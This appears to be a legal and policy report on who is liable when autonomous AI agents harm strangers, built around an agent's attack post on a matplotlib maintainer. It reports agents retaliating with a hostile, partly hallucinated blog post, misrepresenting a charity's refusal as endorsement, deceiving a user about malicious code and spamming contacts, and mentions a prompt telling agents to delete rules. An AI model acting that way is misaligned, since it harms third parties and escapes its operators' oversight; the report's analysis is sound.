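If Shambaugh sued for libel, most of his claim would probably fail at the first step. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that calling something an opinion does not protect it if it implies a fact that can be proved false, so "In my opinion he's a thief" can still be libel. But a writer who sets out true facts and draws a harsh conclusion from them is usually safe, because readers can judge the conclusion for themselves. The statements below come from the parts of the post that The Shamblog reproduces.

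| Statement in the agent's post | Type | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the pull request because he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors" | Fact | True in substance, so no claim |
| "He hid comments from other bots on the issue" | Fact | GitHub's records could confirm or refute it, but it would hardly damage anyone's reputation |
| The change "threatened him" and made him wonder, "what's my value?" | Speculation about motive | Probably not libel, because the agent introduces it as what it thinks happened |
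| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | Opinion | Nobody could prove it true or false |
| He is a gatekeeper acting on "prejudice" | Opinion | A harsh view of a decision that the post describes |

The speculation about motive is the hardest to judge. People can testify about why they did something, so a court could treat a motive as a fact. An invented quotation can also be libel, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). But the agent quoted an imagined thought just after saying that it was guessing, and few readers would have thought Shambaugh had actually said it.

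Shambaugh might have a stronger claim based on the parts of the post he calls hallucinated. If one of those details was false and damaging, it would support an ordinary libel claim, but he has not listed them publicly. He could also argue that the post misled readers by accusing him of hypocrisy without mentioning that he had found the speed-up himself and offered it to others. Many states allow a claim when true statements create a false impression, although "hypocrite" is close to an opinion.

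Publication would be easy to prove, since the agent put the post on a public website and linked to it from the pull request. Plaintiffs who sue over chatbots often find this harder. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the activist Robby Starbuck had to rely partly on the chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams (2026) accepted this for the time being, because a judge at that stage must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

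The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A private person who can prove a real loss generally needs to show only negligence. Shambaugh would have a good argument that he was a private person. The attack made him widely known, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the plaintiff famous.

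Damage would be harder to prove. In his second post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had "persuaded large swaths of internet commenters", but he has not reported losing work or money. A private plaintiff can also recover for humiliation and distress if there is evidence of them, but a defence lawyer would quote his remark to Weiss that the attack "didn't bother me personally". Without proof of harm, he would need to show actual malice, because AI contributions to open-source software are a matter of public concern. The solar company Wolf River Electric has a more typical claim. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Wolf River says customers left after an AI platform wrongly reported that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company.

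So the claim looks weak, and Shambaugh himself took the view in March that the post was not libellous. California and New York, among other states, give a libel plaintiff one year to sue, which for this post ends in February 2027. Another maintainer could easily have a stronger claim if an agent falsely accused them of theft or invented a criminal record for them, and the main dispute would then be over who is liable.

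### The operator who ordered nothing

MJ Rathbun's operator says they neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up, but that would not be a complete defence. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, treats a statement as published if somebody communicates it intentionally or "by a negligent act". It also says that people who know of defamatory matter on property they control, and unreasonably leave it there, can be liable for its continued publication. Judges developed that rule for cases like graffiti on a tavern wall and may hesitate to apply it to a website, but it fits an operator who learned of the angry reaction to a post and left the post online.

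To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show what a reasonable operator would have done differently. OpenClaw's default files are useful evidence because they included an instruction for agents to ask before acting publicly when in doubt. This operator's published file had no such line, and the operator had also answered the agent's reports with "you respond, dont ask me".

The harm must also have been foreseeable. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) appeared on 4 February, a week before the attack. It reports that the software engineer Chris Boyd gave an OpenClaw agent access to iMessage, and that the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. An operator who followed the news could therefore have expected unwanted messages. The operator could argue that a personal attack was not foreseeable, since Shambaugh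 himself knew of no earlier case like it. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not its exact form. An operator who tells a language model to blog often about its dealings on GitHub should expect it to eventually write something false about somebody there.

Not reading the post would help the operator more if the plaintiff were a public figure. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), recklessness means having in fact had serious doubts about the truth of a statement. An operator who never saw the statement can't have doubted it, and so may be safer than one who skimmed the draft and felt uneasy. Deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as recklessness, but a general habit of not checking might not be enough. The advantage shrinks once somebody complains, because a refusal to retract can be evidence of actual malice, as Adams notes.

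In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The law firm Baker Botts gives its start date as 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted".

The rule is narrow because the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. MJ Rathbun's operator could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to write about a maintainer's insecurities, or that the company behind the model was partly to blame. Much of the evidence for the barred defense would therefore still be admitted. The plaintiff would also still have to prove that the operator failed to use ordinary care,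 which state law already required of everyone, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The rule matters only if California law governs the case, and nobody has established where this operator lives.

An earlier Canadian decision is consistent with AB 316. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* describes *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information given by its website's chatbot. But Moffatt was a customer who had relied on the chatbot and could see whose website it was.

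### The company that trained the model

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that someone libelled in an AI-assisted newspaper article would have a better chance against the newspaper than against the AI's developer (AEI, 2025). By the same reasoning, Shambaugh would have a better chance against the operator whose agent published the post, even though a developer usually has more money and is easier to find.

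US lawsuits over false statements by AI are all fairly recent. In June 2026, Volokh's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, published in Reason, counted the eighth and ninth. None of the suits below is known to have ended in a verdict against the developer.

| Lawsuit | Alleged false statement | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
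| *Starbuck v. Meta* | The activist took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 | The parties settled in 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | A state attorney general was suing the company | Wolf River sued in March 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Women had accused him of sexual assault, among 22 listed outputs | The judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | The judge let most of the claim proceed on 14 September 2026, and Keene amended it a month later |
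| *Grybniak v. Google* and *Grybniak v. X.AI* | Courts had found a businessman responsible for deceptive conduct or fraud | Grybniak had sued both companies by June 2026 |

*Walters* is the only one of these cases in which a court weighed the evidence. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the journalist who received the false answer knew ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and he admitted he had suffered no loss. The judge rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent merely for releasing a product it knew would make mistakes, because that would be liability without fault.

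Goldman thought the case was too weak to settle much. He pointed out that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in suing, and that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard courts measure it against.

The two rulings against Google in 2026 show some of the limits of *Walters*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) covers the case of James Keene, who once worked undercover in prison for the FBI. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said that Keene was serving life without parole and cited a Wikipedia page that did not say this. Judge Thomas Durkin held that somebody who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts, unlike a journalist who knowingly asks a chatbot to write something. Durkin did not let Keene sue over a statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene had pleaded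 guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, although a court later expunged the conviction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the amended complaint alleges that the false statements continued into late September.

In Starbuck's case, Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers before anyone had established which users saw them. She also gave weight to two letters that Starbuck sent Google's legal department before the statements he sued over. She decided the case on ordinary principles, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her calling it "a new frontier for defamation law". Neither judge has found that Google defamed anyone.

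A defence based on disclaimers would be weaker against Shambaugh than in *Walters*, because readers of the agent's blog never agreed to a developer's terms or saw its warnings. But his claim would be weaker in other ways. A developer whose model wrote the post only returned text to the operator's software, which then published it. Shambaugh also could not have warned the developer, because he didn't know which company's model the agent was using. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, 2026) advises plaintiffs to concentrate on errors that continue after a complaint, which would not help someone whom an agent attacked only once.

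A plaintiff could instead blame the model's design. In his Shamblog post about the operator, Shambaugh wrote that the most remarkable thing about the agent's personality file was "how unremarkable it is", and that it showed no sign of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. If so, the plaintiff could argue that a well-designed model would have refused to write the attack. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that claims about design have done comparatively well, and cites a Florida court that let a lawsuit proceed over a minor's conversations with a chatbot. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, gives a qualified defence of negligence as a basis for holding the developers of such models liable, but he is mainly concerned with physical injury. Judges might not let a plaintiff avoid the constitutional limits on libel by describing damage to a reputation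 as a design fault.

Volokh sees an argument for making developers pay anyway. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, he quotes Justice Byron White's remark that businesses outside the media have to pay for the damage they cause "as a cost of doing business". He thinks one can reasonably say the same of AI companies, but finds the question hard. Many companies have so far avoided a ruling on it. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) says they settle most US claims for fear that one verdict would encourage many more.

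Germany may offer a stranger a quicker remedy. Techdirt reports that a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. Google is fighting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). German courts don't need proof of fault to order someone to stop making an unlawful statement, which would suit a person who mainly wants a post taken down. They also recognise insult as a wrong, so the lines about Shambaugh's insecurity might matter more there. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute, had asked three years earlier whether a bot can insult a human, when the question still felt hypothetical, according to the institute's *The bot that bit back* (2026).

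### The authors of the agent framework

The disclaimer in OpenClaw's licence is a term between the software's authors and its users. Shambaugh never accepted it, so he has not given up any right to sue the authors. But he would still need a legal claim against them, and the licence doesn't give him one.

The authors did not publish the post and had no control over the operator's copy. They also advised caution about public actions in their default file. A plaintiff might argue that they made agents less careful by offering the "Molty prompt", which tells an agent to delete rules that sound corporate. The plaintiff would have to prove that the prompt was available by February 2026 and that this operator used it.

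The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It won't help much when an agent attacks a stranger in a post, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not harm to a reputation. It also excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

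### The company that hosts the post

GitHub hosted the agent's account and, judging by the blog's web address, the blog too. It could have removed the post within minutes. In the United States, Shambaugh could not make GitHub pay for leaving it up, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

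Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), US courts have generally applied the protection even when a service knew about a libellous post, including through a complaint, and did nothing. Plaintiffs have instead tried to argue that the host was careless, but this seldom works. In *Doe v. Snap*, discussed in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* on Eric Goldman's blog, the court held that claiming a company should have monitored or screened other people's communications treats it as a publisher, however the plaintiff words the claim.

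A stranger who wins a libel case against the operator may still be unable to force the host to remove the post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a removal order against the review site Yelp, which had not been a party to the libel case. Many hosts do remove a post voluntarily when they see a judgment.

Section 230 also protects a "user" of an online service, so an operator might argue that the model, or its developer, provided the words. This seems unlikely to succeed, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as its provider, and the operator had set up the agent, given it a blog and told it what sort of thing to write about. Developers have a similar difficulty with text their own models produce. Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case.

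In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires every hosting company to let people report illegal content electronically and to respond to their reports. A host is not liable for content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if a report makes the illegality clear and it fails to act quickly. It has no general duty to search for illegal content. A stranger's report is therefore much more effective if it gives the web address and explains why a statement is false than if it protests in general terms. A post that is mostly opinion is still hard to report successfully, because a host can't easily tell that it is illegal.

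The law of England and Wales deals more directly with anonymous authors. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website can lose its special defence if the claimant could not identify the author and sent a proper notice, and the website did not respond adequately. The website contacts the author, who can agree to removal or provide a name and address. If the author doesn't reply, the website has to take the post down to keep the defence. If an AI agent's operator ignored the messages, the post would be removed but the operator could stay anonymous.

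### Finding an anonymous operator

A US plaintiff who doesn't know whom to sue can file against "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand records from the companies involved. Before granting it, judges examine whether the claim has any substance, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. Two state decisions have been especially influential in how judges do this.

In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous author, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of that case against the author's right to anonymity. The Delaware Supreme Court simplified this test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). A plaintiff there must still try to notify the author and have enough evidence to defeat a request for judgment without a trial. The plaintiff does not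 need evidence of actual malice at this stage, because nobody can prove what an unknown person was thinking.

These tests would be a serious obstacle for Shambaugh. A judge would sort the statements in the post much as the table above does, and could refuse to order the operator's name disclosed because most of them are opinions. The same tests protect a whistleblower from being identified by an angry employer with no real case. But they also mean that a stranger may never learn who ran an agent whose attack was cruel but not defamatory.

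An agent's operator would probably resist being identified by claiming a right to speak anonymously, but if the case went ahead, they would want to say that the words were not theirs. Courts have not had to decide whether a person can claim constitutional protection for a post they say they neither wrote nor read. A court could avoid this question by protecting the readers' interest in the speech, or the operator's interest in running the blog.

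If the judge agreed, the search would normally begin with GitHub, which may have the account's email address and the internet addresses used to log in. A second demand, to the internet provider, could match an address to a subscriber's name. The search would fail if the operator used a false name and a service that hides the user's location, or if the provider had already deleted its records. The address might also lead only to the rented server, and the plaintiff would then have to go to the company that rented it out.

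A model developer could have better information, including a name on a payment card and perhaps the request that produced the post. But the plaintiff has to know which developer to ask, and developers commonly delete customers' text after a few weeks. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, also bars some services from giving private litigants the contents of communications, although they may hand over account details. How far that law covers requests to a language model is unsettled.

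MJ Rathbun's operator made this harder by switching between several companies' models. A plaintiff might need a separate demand for each company, and some of the companies could be in countries where a US court order has no direct force. One company might hold the request that led to the attack, another the session in which the agent changed its personality file, and a third nothing relevant. Each could truthfully answer that its records don't show who wanted the post. The most practical approach might be to ask each company to search for an unusual sentence from the post, if it still had the text and could search it.

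The operator's own machine would normally have the fullest record. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the framework keeps transcripts and other information from one session to the next. This operator deleted the machine. US courts can punish people who destroy evidence after they should have expected a lawsuit, and in federal court a judge who finds that they meant to hide it can tell the jury to assume it would have hurt their case. But Shambaugh had not threatened to sue, and he had himself asked the operator to shut the agent down.

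The cost would put many people off. Even an uncontested demand for records can cost thousands of dollars in lawyers' fees, and the operator, GitHub or an internet provider can object at each stage. MLRC's *Digital Review September 2025* (2025), from an association of media lawyers, describes users who criticised immigration raids and then challenged demands for their identities. A judge ordered Meta not to comply while the challenge continued. Many US states also make a plaintiff pay the other side's fees if a court dismisses a weak claim over public speech. English courts can order a company to identify a wrongdoer, but the person who asks normally pays the company's costs.

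### The AI Village emails

Sage published its logs, so Pike did not need a court order to find out who ran the agent that thanked him. But he would have had trouble bringing a claim, because unwanted email is often lawful. The main US statute, the CAN-SPAM Act, covers messages whose primary purpose is to promote a commercial product or service, and it does not require the recipient's consent. The sender must provide a postal address and a way to opt out, and must not disguise where the message came from.

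The table shows how the main laws would apply to the two batches of AI Village emails, assuming each law covers Sage.

| Law | The thank-you note to Pike | The autumn emails about a benefits tool and a puzzle game |
|---|---|---|
| US CAN-SPAM Act | Not covered, because it sold nothing | Probably not covered, because the agents were not promoting a commercial product |
| UK rules on electronic marketing | Probably not marketing | Probably marketing, with consent needed for individuals but not for most organisations |
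| EU rules on electronic marketing | Probably not marketing | Uncertain, since national laws differ on promotion without a commercial aim |
| UK and EU data protection law | Covered, because a named person's address is personal data | Covered when an agent wrote to a named person |

These laws regulate what a message is for and whose data the sender used, whether a person or an agent wrote it. They therefore have no direct equivalent of Willison's principle that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

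Even if CAN-SPAM had applied, Pike could not have sued under it, because regulators, state attorneys general and internet service providers can enforce the Act but ordinary recipients can't. A claim for interference with his property would probably have failed too. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel sued a former employee who had emailed thousands of its staff, and the California Supreme Court ruled against the company because the messages neither damaged its computers nor stopped them from working. A single thank-you note has far less effect on a computer than those emails did. RubyGems could more easily show that kind of harm, because it had to close registrations for four days.

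The UK's marketing rules go further than the American ones. The regulator treats promotion of a non-profit's aims as marketing, so an email promoting a free benefits tool can count. A sender generally needs consent before emailing marketing to an individual. Emails to a company's address don't need consent, but they must not conceal who is behind them. A person who suffers damage from a breach of these rules can claim compensation.

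Data protection law fits the Pike email best. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, an organisation that gets a person's details from someone else or from a public source has to tell that person who it is, why it is using the details and where it found them. If it uses the details to contact the person, it must say this no later than the first message. Opus 4.5 had taken Pike's address from a code change on GitHub. The email linked to the AI Village but did not name Sage, so it probably did not meet the requirement.

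Whether those laws applied to Sage is less certain. They cover organisations established in the UK or EU, wherever the recipient lives. They also cover organisations established elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the UK or EU, or monitor their behaviour there, but sending a thank-you note may be neither. Where the laws apply, a recipient can ask for a copy of the data, object to its use and complain to a regulator without paying a lawyer. Compensation is less likely. The EU's top court held in 2023 that the person must have suffered some damage from the breach, and a minute's irritation might not qualify.

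The same law could apply to MJ Rathbun's operator if they live in the EU or the UK, because the agent searched for personal information about Shambaugh and published conclusions from it. The law exempts people who handle data for purely private purposes, but the EU court decided in 2003 that this exemption doesn't cover publishing data to everyone on the internet. The operator could still rely on protections for free expression. A regulator would also need to identify the operator.

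Heifer, a charity, refused the agents, but they presented its refusal as an endorsement of an anti-poverty tool. Heifer would have a weak libel claim, because saying that a charity approves of such a tool hardly lowers its reputation. It might have a stronger claim under US trademark law, which forbids some false suggestions of endorsement, but it would have to show that people were likely to be misled about its connection with the tool.

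### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who provides an AI system meant to deal directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must be told clearly, no later than the start of the first interaction. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives them no separate right to compensation.

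The duty took effect too late to cover the Christmas emails or the attack on Shambaugh. The email to Pike would probably have met it anyway, since the sender's name and the notice at the foot both identified an AI. It is less clear that MJ Rathbun's GitHub profile would have, because it described a "Scientific Coder" and visitors had to go to the agent's website to learn that it was an AI.

It can also be hard to tell who provides a self-hosted agent. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to systems covered by Article 50, so OpenClaw's developers might have to build in a disclosure. An operator who assembles an agent and uses it under their own name might also be its provider. Yue, who wrote his own agent in 306 lines of code, fits that description better than someone who installs OpenClaw and changes a personality file. Article 50 doesn't put this duty on someone who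 only uses another provider's system.

California's bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. It would not cover a thank-you email, an attack on a maintainer or the fake accounts that argued with Demir.

Neither of these disclosure rules requires an agent to reveal who runs it. The GDPR's requirement that an organisation identify itself is more useful to someone with a complaint, but it depends on the operator being honest.

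### Should operators pay without proof of fault?

Much of the difficulty comes from having to prove what an operator should have done, and some scholars would reduce it by changing how the law treats people who use agents. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because software has no intentions, the law should judge its conduct, and the people and companies that use it, by objective standards such as negligence or strict liability. They compare this to the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. They see no reason why a business should owe less care because it used software.

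There are good arguments for strict liability. Negligence can be hard for a stranger to prove, because the operator has the files and transcripts and can delete them, while the stranger often has only the finished post. Negligence law also focuses more on how carefully somebody ran an agent than on whether they should have run it at all. An operator who had to pay for every wrong would consider both, and might decide an unsupervised blog was not worth the risk.

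The US Constitution is a major obstacle to imposing liability for libel without fault. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states set their own standard for claims by private people, as long as they required some fault. Later decisions may allow strict liability when the subject is purely private, but an argument about AI in open-source software is not purely private. A state legislature therefore probably could not make MJ Rathbun's operator pay for the post regardless of fault. The judge in *Walters* had much the same worry in refusing to treat every known risk of error as negligence.

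Ayres and Balkin's approach suggests a way around this. A court could treat the agent's words as the operator's own and ask whether a reasonable person who had done the same research would have published them. Somebody who looked up Shambaugh's record and then invented damaging details about him would be at least careless, and the operator would be liable for that carelessness even if they were asleep when the post went up. The plaintiff would still have to prove fault, but could do so from the post and the public record, without the deleted transcripts. It is unknown whether the Supreme Court would accept attributing fault to a person on the basis of what software did.

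Another objection is that strict liability could be unfair to a hobbyist, who can't retrain a model or inspect how it works. The developer may be better able to prevent some attacks, but might have less reason to try if operators always paid. Strict liability could also discourage people from running harmless agents, especially if insurers wouldn't cover them. These objections seem stronger for an operator who kept the default cautions and approved public posts than for one who told an agent to answer critics without asking. A legislature could account for this difference by presuming negligence and letting operators rebut the presumption with their instructions and logs, which would give them a reason to keep those records. In libel cases, the presumption would need to satisfy *Gertz*.

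Giving an agent its own legal identity could make it harder for strangers to collect compensation. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure, called the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. A person harmed by such a firm would have a named defendant to sue. But owners are normally shielded from a company's debts, so unless the law required the firm to hold insurance or enough money to pay claims, its owner could leave it with almost nothing.

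## How platforms responded, and proposals to tie agents to operators

A lawsuit can take years and may never reveal who the operator is. The companies and projects whose services an agent uses can act much sooner. GitHub, for example, could have closed MJ Rathbun's account on the day of the attack.

### What GitHub did about the agent

GitHub announced no action against the account or the post. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that a GitHub spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms of service. The terms let a person set up a "machine account" with a valid email address if they take responsibility for its actions.

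The Register also reported that the post attacking Shambaugh had disappeared from the agent's blog, and could not tell whether the agent, its operator or GitHub had removed it. The Register may have followed a broken link, since the agent had posted one in its first comment. If anyone did remove the post, it soon came back. It was online when Mossdorf wrote about the case, and Shambaugh later noted that it had stayed up after the apology, which suggested to him that the operator was not present.

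Under the version of GitHub's terms in effect since 27 April 2026, only a human may create an account, and each person may have one free machine account as well as a free personal one. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Owners don't have to give a real name unless they pay for the account or sign up on behalf of a company, so GitHub may not know who the responsible person is.

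GitHub's rules on machine accounts don't require owners to label them as automated. The Register noted that GitHub does not say whether owners must provide a working public email address, answer inquiries or take part in any complaints process beyond GitHub's abuse-reporting system. The Register wrote to the Gmail address on the agent's account and got no reply.

GitHub had possible grounds to intervene, since its policies forbid harassment and its terms let it remove content that breaks them. If the agent had registered the account by itself, that would have been another breach, but it isn't publicly known who registered it. GitHub may have decided that the post was harsh opinion about a public decision, and a court might see most of it the same way. GitHub did suspend the fake accounts in the AISI case, but the agent there had submitted malicious code.

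Shambaugh asked GitHub's representatives to keep the account "so there is a public record of this event", as he wrote on The Shamblog after the operator's statement. The account had gone inactive the day before. Its activity had helped him show that software was running it for 59 hours, and if GitHub had deleted it, other people could not have checked this. But keeping the account may have kept the attack on him online. GitHub did not publicly respond to his request.

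A platform can avoid this conflict by hiding a page from the public but keeping a copy. GitHub later chose a similar approach for spam pull requests. In February it planned to let maintainers delete them, but by June it had decided on an archive that only a project's administrators can see. It said that some organisations cannot delete records for legal reasons and that many maintainers want to keep them for context. The archive does not cover accounts or blog posts.

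### New controls over pull requests

GitHub did more about the volume of contributions than about this agent. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that the number of pull requests developers merged each month rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million by June 2026, while a human still takes about as long to review one. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started over 40% of all pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. Many of those agents were probably working for developers on their own projects, so the figures don't measure how much unwanted work reached volunteers.

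GitHub introduced the first new controls on 13 February, two days after Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request. *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people who already have permission to change its code. The attack probably did not prompt the change, because GitHub had already been discussing low-quality contributions with maintainers.

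In June, GitHub let projects cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that someone who reaches the cap must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens for a user count towards that user's cap, but drafts do not. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) describes a setting added in late June that stops outsiders from opening issues. That setting would have blocked the AI Village's "outreach issues" in March. From August, an organisation could set one cap for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

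The caps would not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun needed only one pull request to start the dispute. Restricting pull requests to collaborators would have kept out the agent, but also the new programmers Shambaugh had written the issue for. None of the settings applies to a post on a contributor's own blog.

GitHub acknowledged that a cap in one project does nothing about an account that submits work to hundreds of them, and in June it was still exploring limits that would apply across projects. MJ Rathbun kept submitting code elsewhere after its apology, so such a limit could at least have slowed it down.

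GitHub also began to record more about who submits code. Someone uploading a change can enter any name and email address as the author's. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) announces a lasting record of the account that uploaded the change. This would help a maintainer whose name someone had forged. In the matplotlib case, people already knew the account but not the name of the person behind it.

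### OpenClaw and the model developers

OpenClaw has changed its defaults since February, though it's unclear whether the attack prompted the change. The new scheduled check reports to the owner by direct message. This helps operators who want to know what their agents are doing, but MJ Rathbun's operator had preferred not to get messages.

OpenClaw, whose users' agents bother maintainers of other projects, also has to deal with spam. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw said in GitHub's June announcement that the project receives "a huge volume of pull requests" and had to build its own bots to fight spam.

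The companies that train the models have rules about third parties, but a stranger can do little with them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its services for harassment or defamation, so OpenAI could close an operator's account over a post like the one about Shambaugh. But Shambaugh did not know which company's model had written the post about him, so he could not tell where to complain. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model to behave, which includes treating people who are not its principals with consideration and not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. These written aims don't guarantee the behaviour, since Claude Mythos 5 deceived Demir when he warned that its code was malicious.

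Some people tried to stop the agent themselves by filling its GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding. Wikipedia's editors also used this string. Shambaugh reported on The Shamblog that when he asked chatbots to research his case, they often broke off the conversation. He thought the subject was setting off their safety filters, but a reader, Kim Bruning, suggested that Claude was refusing because it had read the string on the agent's pages. If so, the string may have done more to hinder Shambaugh's research than to stop the agent, which kept working and could use other companies' models anyway.

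Shambaugh told Weiss that safeguards are needed at every level, from the companies that train models to frameworks like OpenClaw and the operators themselves.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Many open source projects have written their own rules. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) compares their situation to that of Usenet, an early discussion network. New students joined Usenet every September and learned its customs, until 1993, when commercial internet providers began bringing in newcomers all year round. Pull requests similarly made it easier to contribute to open source, and AI has now made it so easy that reviewers can't keep up.

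| Rule | Example | Cost to an honest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| A person must understand the change and be able to explain it | Matplotlib, Kubernetes | More work before submitting, and less room to learn from a rough attempt |
| The contributor must disclose any use of AI | Ghostty | Closer scrutiny than somebody who lies |
| A trusted member must vouch for a newcomer | Projects that use Vouch | A delay, or no way in for someone who knows nobody |
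| An outsider may have only a few pull requests open | Homebrew | A wait, mainly for productive contributors |
| Only collaborators may submit code | Any project that uses GitHub's February setting | No chance to submit a first change |

Rules that require contributors to understand their changes come closest to what Shambaugh needed, because they give him a person to talk to. Schmalbach, a software developer, describes such a rule at Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers. The human contributor must test, understand and explain the change and personally respond to reviewers' comments, or the project may close the pull request. MJ Rathbun's operator, who left the agent to answer comments, would have broken the requirement to respond personally even if the code had been perfect.

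Disclosure rules are less demanding. Ghostty, a terminal program by Mitchell Hashimoto, has required contributors to disclose AI help since August 2025. This lets reviewers decide how closely to read the code, but contributors who expect to be refused for using AI have a reason not to disclose it. An agent could also satisfy the rule by disclosing that it is an AI, without revealing who runs it.

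Ghostty later moved towards accepting code only by invitation. Hashimoto also created Vouch, a tool that keeps people from taking part until a trusted maintainer vouches for them. An agent could still win a maintainer's trust, as a useful bug fix might have done in the AISI case, but the maintainer would have had a reason to find out who was behind it before vouching. The burden falls mostly on newcomers without contacts, the people a "Good first issue" label is supposed to attract. GitHub concedes that restrictions can affect honest first-time contributors most, so it makes its own controls optional.

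A limit on open pull requests is gentler. Schmalbach points out that it allows a beginner to work on one change while stopping somebody who submits many generated ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs and Linux, said the limit let the project keep accepting outside work at a rate its maintainers could handle.

Some projects have tried to remove the incentive to submit poor work. The curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of AI-written ones, each of which took hours to check. The change also ended payments to honest researchers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, told The Register that he thought people, rather than agents, had been sending in the output of AI tools. Shambaugh likewise told Weiss that most of the poor contributions he sees come from people using chatbots or agents. A ban that covers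 only agents would miss most of this work, but a rule that somebody must understand the code applies to submissions from both people and agents.

Borgquite, a reader of The Shamblog, suggested charging AI agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each pull request, which might make operators more cautious. Another reader worried that a determined agent would extort the money from someone. A simpler problem is that the fee would reward an agent for passing as human.

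These rules all depend on maintainers recognising an agent or on contributors being honest. Shambaugh told Weiss that he "totally got lucky" because the agent's website identified it as an AI and its writing did not sound human. The rules also leave most of the enforcement to the recipients. Sage's approval tool, by contrast, requires the operator's staff to review a message before it reaches a stranger.

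### How an agent could carry its operator's identity

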